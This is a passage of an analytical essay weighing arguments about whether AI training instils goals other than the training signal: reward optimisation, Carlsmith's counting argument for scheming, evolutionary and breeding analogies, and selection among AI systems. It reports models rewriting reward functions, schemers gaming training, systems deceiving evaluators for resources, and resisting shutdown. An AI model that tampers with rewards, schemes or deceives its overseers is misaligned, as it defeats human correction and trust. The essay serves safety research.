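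By Turner's own criterion, which is stricter and more useful, a reward optimiser reliably chooses reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward. In 2024 Anthropic gave a model opportunities to cheat in increasingly serious ways, ending with rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1% of trials, which supports Turner.

The experiments on o3 suggest the opposite. In the honesty test, the late version usually kept its promise instead of finishing the task, but only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This result comes close to meeting the criterion, though only in a narrow setting and with beliefs the researchers had implanted. It does not show o3 interfering with the reward signal.

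So Turner was right to reject the inference from "training rewards X" to "the network wants X", which treats the training signal as a goal. The first version of the argument made roughly the opposite mistake by giving too little weight to what a network brings to reinforcement learning, which is a large part of its inductive bias.

### Counting possible goals

The most widely discussed argument that training might produce dangerous goals is based on how many goals would lead a model to perform well. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers a narrow kind of scheming, in which a model performs well in training because this will help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. If performing well is a good way to gain power, then a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do it. A model with the goal of proving theorems would behave the same in training as one with the goal of filling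 the world with paperclips. The goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific.

Carlsmith's subjective estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its own training and was trained by standard methods. The estimate depends on much more than counting.

The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Describing training as a draw needs justification, because training does not pick networks at random.

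The model with two weights shows how misleading it can be to predict the result of training by counting solutions. Its solutions form an infinite line, and almost all of them have enormous weights that nearly cancel. With weights of (−299, 100), for example, a red door still scores 1, but a blue door scores −299 and a red object that isn't a door scores 300. Somebody who treated every solution as equally likely would expect weights like these, but gradient descent from zero reaches (0.1, 0.3), the solution closest to the starting point.

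In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar point about real networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, noting that the same reasoning would prove that networks cannot learn anything general. Suppose a network trains on half of 1,024 yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to answer the other half, and only one gets them all right. If training picked one at random, the network would get about half of the new questions right. When the questions follow a pattern, real networks usually do much better, so something in the training method must favour solutions that generalise.

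Engineers had to work hard to prevent *overfitting*, in which a network memorises its examples and fails on new ones. Their precautions cannot be the whole explanation for this success, because networks tend to fit simple functions even without any special penalty on complexity. But nobody has yet done this work for scheming, so it is partly right to object that the success with overfitting is no reason for confidence about scheming.

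Overfitting is easier to detect than scheming. Engineers find overfitting by testing a network on examples they kept out of training, and they can discard any network that fails. A schemer behaves well whenever it thinks that good behaviour will help it later, so neither the training signal nor the usual tests would weed it out.

The same difference limits another comparison. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible ones for evolution to have found them. Creationists who argue this overlook that selection accumulates partial successes, as it did with the genes that darkened Castle's rats.

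This is a good reply to the claim that training could never find a rare kind of goal, but selection finds rare things only when they score better. The schemer and the honest model score the same in training, as the door and the colour did, so accumulating successes does not separate them.

Carlsmith recognises that counting possible goals can leave out the pressures that training applies, and lists several that work against schemers. A schemer must work out why good performance serves its goal and watch for chances to act on that goal, which takes effort that a model with simpler motives can spend on the task. Before a model understands that it is in training, a long-term goal will sometimes reduce its reward, and gradient descent will then weaken the goal.

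Carlsmith also reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace. Once a schemer does whatever scores well, its score no longer depends on which long-term goal it has. Gradient descent then does not favor keeping that goal, and other changes in training might shift it. A model that schemes to protect its goal could therefore lose the goal anyway.

The counting argument rests on the assumption that a model could have almost any goal, so it does not treat the training signal as a goal. Its simplest form ignores inductive bias. Carlsmith's version is more careful, because it does not depend on every goal being equally likely. Carlsmith reasonably claims only that scheming deserves serious weight unless somebody can say what would prevent it. Good performance in training does not rule out scheming, but we can infer very little about its probability from the number of possible schemers.

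### Predicting motives from selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research combined several of these ideas in 2025. They treat a model as a mixture of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence what it does. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that it causes rewarded behaviour.

On this account, at least three kinds of model could earn the highest scores. The first has reward, or something closely tied to it, as its goal. The second is a schemer, which seeks reward to serve a later aim. The third has a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. A model that actually has the goal its developers intended is at a disadvantage if the scorer is flawed. If 5% of the tasks reward only cheating, a model that never cheats will earn at most 95% of the available reward, and training will favour patterns that earn more.

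Several kinds of model can reach the top score, so selection doesn't favor any one of them. The formula for reinforcement learning gives the same result, because the push is zero for any pattern that earns exactly the average. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add assumptions about which patterns are likely before selection acts, based on factors such as simplicity and what the model learned in pretraining. They avoid both errors by treating reward as only one of the goals a model might acquire and by accounting explicitly for inductive bias.

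But appealing to the bias explains little until somebody measures it. In inoculation experiments, models that cheated for the same reward turned out differently depending on whether an instruction had permitted the cheating. A supporter can say that the instruction changed which pattern produced the behaviour, which is probably true. But if the supporter identifies the pattern only after seeing how the model turned out, the explanation is no better than Driesch's entelechy.

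A prediction made before training would be more convincing. Researchers could record how often a model reasons about its grader before reinforcement learning begins, and how much reward those attempts earn compared with the rest. They could use these two numbers to estimate how fast the habit should spread, then train the model and check the estimate. As a control, they could train a second copy on tasks where reasoning about the grader brings no advantage.

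## Arguments from human evolution to AI training

Many people who expect AI systems to develop their own goals argue from human evolution rather than from experiments or formulas. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet people want good food, friends and music, and many choose to have no children. They conclude by analogy that training will produce AI systems that want something other than what their developers intended.

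An analogy is good evidence if the same cause produces the result in both cases. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon breeders and argued that nature selects in a similar way. His analogy worked because heritable differences and unequal breeding occur in both. Hyatt compared a lineage of ammonites to an ageing animal, and his analogy failed because nothing in a lineage wears out as a body does. So before arguing from human evolution to AI training, we need to know why humans came to want what they want, and whether the same cause operates in training.

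### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this analogy central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, begins with squirrels. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, so the instinct spread. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, but it would have to understand winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before they could understand any of this.

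Humans acquired their taste for sugar in a similar way. In our ancestors' food, sweetness went with nutrition, and linking sweetness to pleasure took less genetic change than evolving a concept of nutrition. Later, people learned to manufacture sweets, and the tastiest food became unhealthy. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves performance, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce a jumble of drives that fit the developers' intentions only during training. In their example, the training data do not distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they were helped, so a model could learn either to help or to flatter.

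The argument avoids one error of the eclipse because it doesn't assume that selection determines everything. Much of the outcome depends on what is easiest to build, which is a matter of inductive bias. The language is less careful. The supplement puts quotation marks around what natural selection "wanted", but later warns against repeating "the error of evolution", which implies that someone made an error. This makes human desires look like a failed attempt to build something else, and suggests that a determined designer would fail too.

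The argument can be made without purpose language. Selection kept traits according to their effect on reproduction. Some of those traits were goals, but they were goals for things like sweetness and company rather than the spread of genes. When conditions changed, pursuing the same goals had different effects. Success by some criterion is therefore not enough to infer which goals produced it. This version of the argument is sound, and direct observations of networks in the CoinRun experiments support the same conclusion.

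Human desires for food, sex, children and allies are all closely related to what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it does not follow from human evolution that an AI system would pursue the "pointless and alien" things that *If Anyone Builds It* predicts. The flattery example also needs more evidence, because a model that flatters users may have only a habit of doing so, rather than a goal.

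### Learning within one lifetime

Quintin Pope, one of the critics of counting arguments, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly addresses the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters of this idea point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously within a few thousand years after a long period of slow evolution.

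Pope attributes that growth to the invention of culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and before culture nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not run billions of learning steps, delete the result and then adjust something like a genome by one step. They have no such waste to eliminate, so AI training lacks the cause of the human jump. Pope concludes that the human case holds no lesson for AI developers.

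Pope makes a similar objection about goals. Modern people's brains learned in a world of sweets and contraceptives from the start, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two training runs on different data, while the argument depends on one trained system entering a new setting. Pope sees a closer match to AI training in how a brain acquires values from rewards during a single lifetime, though still not a very informative one.

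The best answer is that people do not learn all their preferences. Babies like sweetness from birth, so selection under the old conditions produced a preference that people still have under new ones. Rewards also differ from goals in Pope's own comparison. Caring for a child can be rewarding, but most parents want the child to do well, and would refuse a drug that gave them the same feeling while the child starved.

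Pope's reply therefore refutes the use of human history to predict a sudden jump in AI ability, but not the modest version of the argument. Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate quickly for other reasons, for instance if AI systems do much of the research. Forecasting that acceleration requires evidence about AI research, which the history of human culture cannot provide.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

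Another reply is that selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose a breeder lets 90% of pale moths reproduce but only 60% of dark ones. The pale moths are then 1.5 times as fit, but the breeder is selecting for pale wings, not for fitness. If the breeder starts to prefer dark wings, the dark moths become fitter.

Selection in nature can reverse in the same way. Bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote can kill their competitors. Once only resistant bacteria remain, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours those that stop. The antidote then becomes useless, and after most bacteria have lost it, making the poison is an advantage again.

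On this view, selection favoured people who wanted food, sex, children and much else, and most people still want these things. Contraception is less of a break with the past than it seems, because people limited their families long before it, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. If this is right, human evolution is, if anything, evidence that the goals an optimization process instils tend to last.

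*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes the same point with cows. Everybody says that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the best milkers leave the most calves. By the same standard, selection favoured humans who hunted, mated, made allies and avoided disease.

But the traits that selection favours are not arbitrary, since survival and reproduction explain both the spread of Manchester's dark moths and their later decline. Similarly, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself may earn rewards for a tactic only until its opponents learn to counter it, but winning remains the criterion. The argument from sugar also requires only that old desires have different effects in new conditions, not that they disappear. A leading proponent of the view that fitness is only a measure accepted this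 point, and objected only to the stronger claim that behaviour will depart from its training almost beyond recognition.

Whether humans count as a failure depends on how we describe what selection favoured. They look like a success if it favoured a desire for children and a failure if it favoured copies of genes. Evolution intended neither, so there is no reason to treat either one as the right standard. AI developers have intentions and can state them, so a mismatch between what they intended and what a model pursues is a real failure.

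### The size of the human population

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures evolution's success by the number of people alive. Humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape, so by this measure the evolution of intelligence was an enormous success, whatever individuals want. The essay adds that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way.

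A commenter answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, and a gene can do this without enlarging the population. Suppose everyone leaves 1.1 surviving offspring on average. A new gene gives its carriers 1% more offspring than their neighbours, but as it spreads it harms everybody, until each individual has 0.2 fewer offspring. The gene keeps spreading because carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone has it, the average is about 0.91 offspring, and the population shrinks by about 9% a generation.

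A large population is a poor measure of what selection favours. The world's cattle together weigh more than all humans, but only because farmers breed them.

The essay also treats evolution as a designer. It calls evolution's designs "subtle, mysterious, and often beyond human comprehension", and counts even many individuals' failure to reproduce as part of the design. As with Driesch's entelechy, it is hard to see what result could count against this claim. The smaller point that animals can keep doing well by a criterion none of them represents holds without a designer. A model whose goals differ from its training signal might likewise behave acceptably for a long time.

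### Breeding as a closer comparison

Some people propose selective breeding as a better comparison than natural selection, because AI developers choose the training text, tasks and scoring much as a breeder chooses which animals become parents. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which mostly get on well with people. Training might work even better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for useful variants while gradient descent calculates each change. A language model can also represent a complex idea such as what its developers want, whereas no dog is born with a concept of the ideal companion.

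Breeding can also produce traits the breeder didn't want. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions insects that became cannibals when experimenters selected for small populations, and hens that became bullies when farmers selected the best layers in each coop. A hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by attacking them. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages of hens by their combined output. Within a few generations, far fewer hens died and egg production rose.

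The optimist replies that a careful breeder could have foreseen these problems, and that developers can supervise a network much more closely by giving it billions of examples of the output they want. This reply is good for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning, which may give a long attempt only a single score.

Darwin wrote that man, when breeding animals, can act "only on external and visible characters". Somebody who scores a model's answers is also limited to what they can observe. But a capable model, unlike a dog, might work out what the scorer is looking for and imitate it without having it.

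The philosopher Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that domestication changes animals only superficially. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle still kick and struggle when distressed. They inherited that instinct from wild ancestors, which a network doesn't have. Whether a network has a comparable tendency depends on its training, including what it learned from text written by people who want to stay alive.

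### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) goes beyond comparing training with evolution and claims that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. He argues that they meet three conditions for it set out by Richard Lewontin, one of the critics of adaptive stories. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to adopt whatever gets results. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will often do better and spread further. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish.

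Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A program that puts somebody out of work can qualify. This defines selfishness by its effects, but Hendrycks also concludes that such systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about goals. He therefore treats a function as a goal, even though a chatbot that spreads because people find it charming is selfish by his definition and may have no goals at all.

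In *The Selfish Machine*, the academic paper behind Boudry's essay, Boudry and Friederich object to another shift in meaning, this time of "selection". Lewontin's conditions cover any kind of selection, including a breeder's, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mainly from blind selection in the wild. Dogs meet all three conditions, and breeders have made most of them friendly. Boudry and Friederich consider an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release. They do not equate domestication with safety, since people also breed fighting dogs.

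Hendrycks had anticipated the objection. He argued that competition leaves people little choice, because a company that selects against selfish traits may lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became safer in a competitive market, partly because passengers avoid airlines with bad records. This shows that competition doesn't always erode safety. But customers, like breeders, select for what they can see. Everybody notices a plane crash, whereas a user may be unable to tell a flattering answer from a good one.

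An equation by the geneticist George Price helps to separate the two sides' claims. If z is some trait and f is how many copies or successors a system leaves, then from one generation to the next

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E[(f/f̄)·Δz]

where f̄ is the average of f and Δz is how much successors differ from their parents. The first term, a covariance, is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the average change between parents and successors, with more weight for parents that leave many.

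Suppose half of all systems have a deceptiveness of 1 and the other half have a deceptiveness of 0, and the deceptive ones leave 20% more successors than the others. The first term is then about +0.045. If developers reduce deceptiveness by 10% in each new version, the second term is about −0.055, and the average falls although selection favours deception. If they reduce it by only 5%, the average rises.

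Hendrycks correctly uses the Price equation to show that Darwinian reasoning applies outside biology, but his argument mainly concerns the equation's first term, which describes selection. Fisher could neglect the effect of mutation because mutations are rare, whereas developers can deliberately change every new version. Assuming that selection must outweigh these changes would repeat the mistake of treating it as the only influence. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) draws a related distinction by using Darwinian evolution, in which lineages keep fixed behaviours and only their shares of the population change, as a benchmark for Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution in AI.

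AI systems may also make the changes between versions. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models systems that design their successors, and defines a system's fitness as the computing power people give it. Average fitness need not rise, because a system can design worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every system has a fixed minimum chance of producing a copy that only copies itself from then on.

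Harris then supposes that a system can gain computing power by being capable and by deceiving its evaluators. If capability can add up to 10 units and deception up to 3, a system needs the maximum of both to reach 13, so selection favours both. This can happen even if nobody wants deceptive systems and no system starts with a selfish aim. The example partly answers Boudry and Friederich's complaint that stories about deceptive AI risk being circular because they assume the selfishness they are meant to explain.

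But the model is based on the assumptions that deception benefits a system and does not reduce its capability. If evaluators usually caught deceptive systems and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment, but admits that systems might still cheat on them.

Both sides agree that AI systems that copy themselves and compete without human control would be dangerous. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a simple version of this. The experiment began with random programs and never copied any of them, so copying had to arise in the programs themselves. Among the programs that could copy themselves, those that solved mathematical problems got more chances to interact with other programs. But programs that could not copy themselves were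 always overwritten eventually, however well they solved the problems. Selection therefore favoured copying over usefulness, as Hendrycks would expect, although a program can copy itself without representing its own survival.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI systems would evolve blindly even if they were free of human control, because intelligent systems could plan their own development. However, even if each system planned its own development, the overall result might still be unplanned. Companies make plans, for example, but competition between them has effects that none of them intended.

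### What one case can support

Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that a process always produces things that want whatever it favours. It also confirms, as the foraging rats did, that a process without aims can produce something with aims. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. The absence of natural selection removes one reason to expect such an instinct, but a model might still resist shutdown because it imitates human writing or has a task to finish.

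One case is weak evidence of how often something happens. Suppose somebody initially considers every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely for how often a process like selection or training produces goals that differ from its criterion. If they count human evolution as one randomly chosen case in which the goals differed, their best estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but there is still a 5% chance that the true frequency is below 22%. Humans are also not a random case, because people discuss them as the only known example of evolution producing general intelligence.

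Squirrels, wolves and rats add little to the human example. They also lack the goal of spreading their genes, but no animal could have had that goal before people discovered genes, so these examples share a cause and are not independent evidence. Language models largely lack this limitation, because a model can represent both its developers' wishes and the grader that scores its work. It could therefore acquire the goal of satisfying either one, and human evolution gives little guidance about which is more likely.
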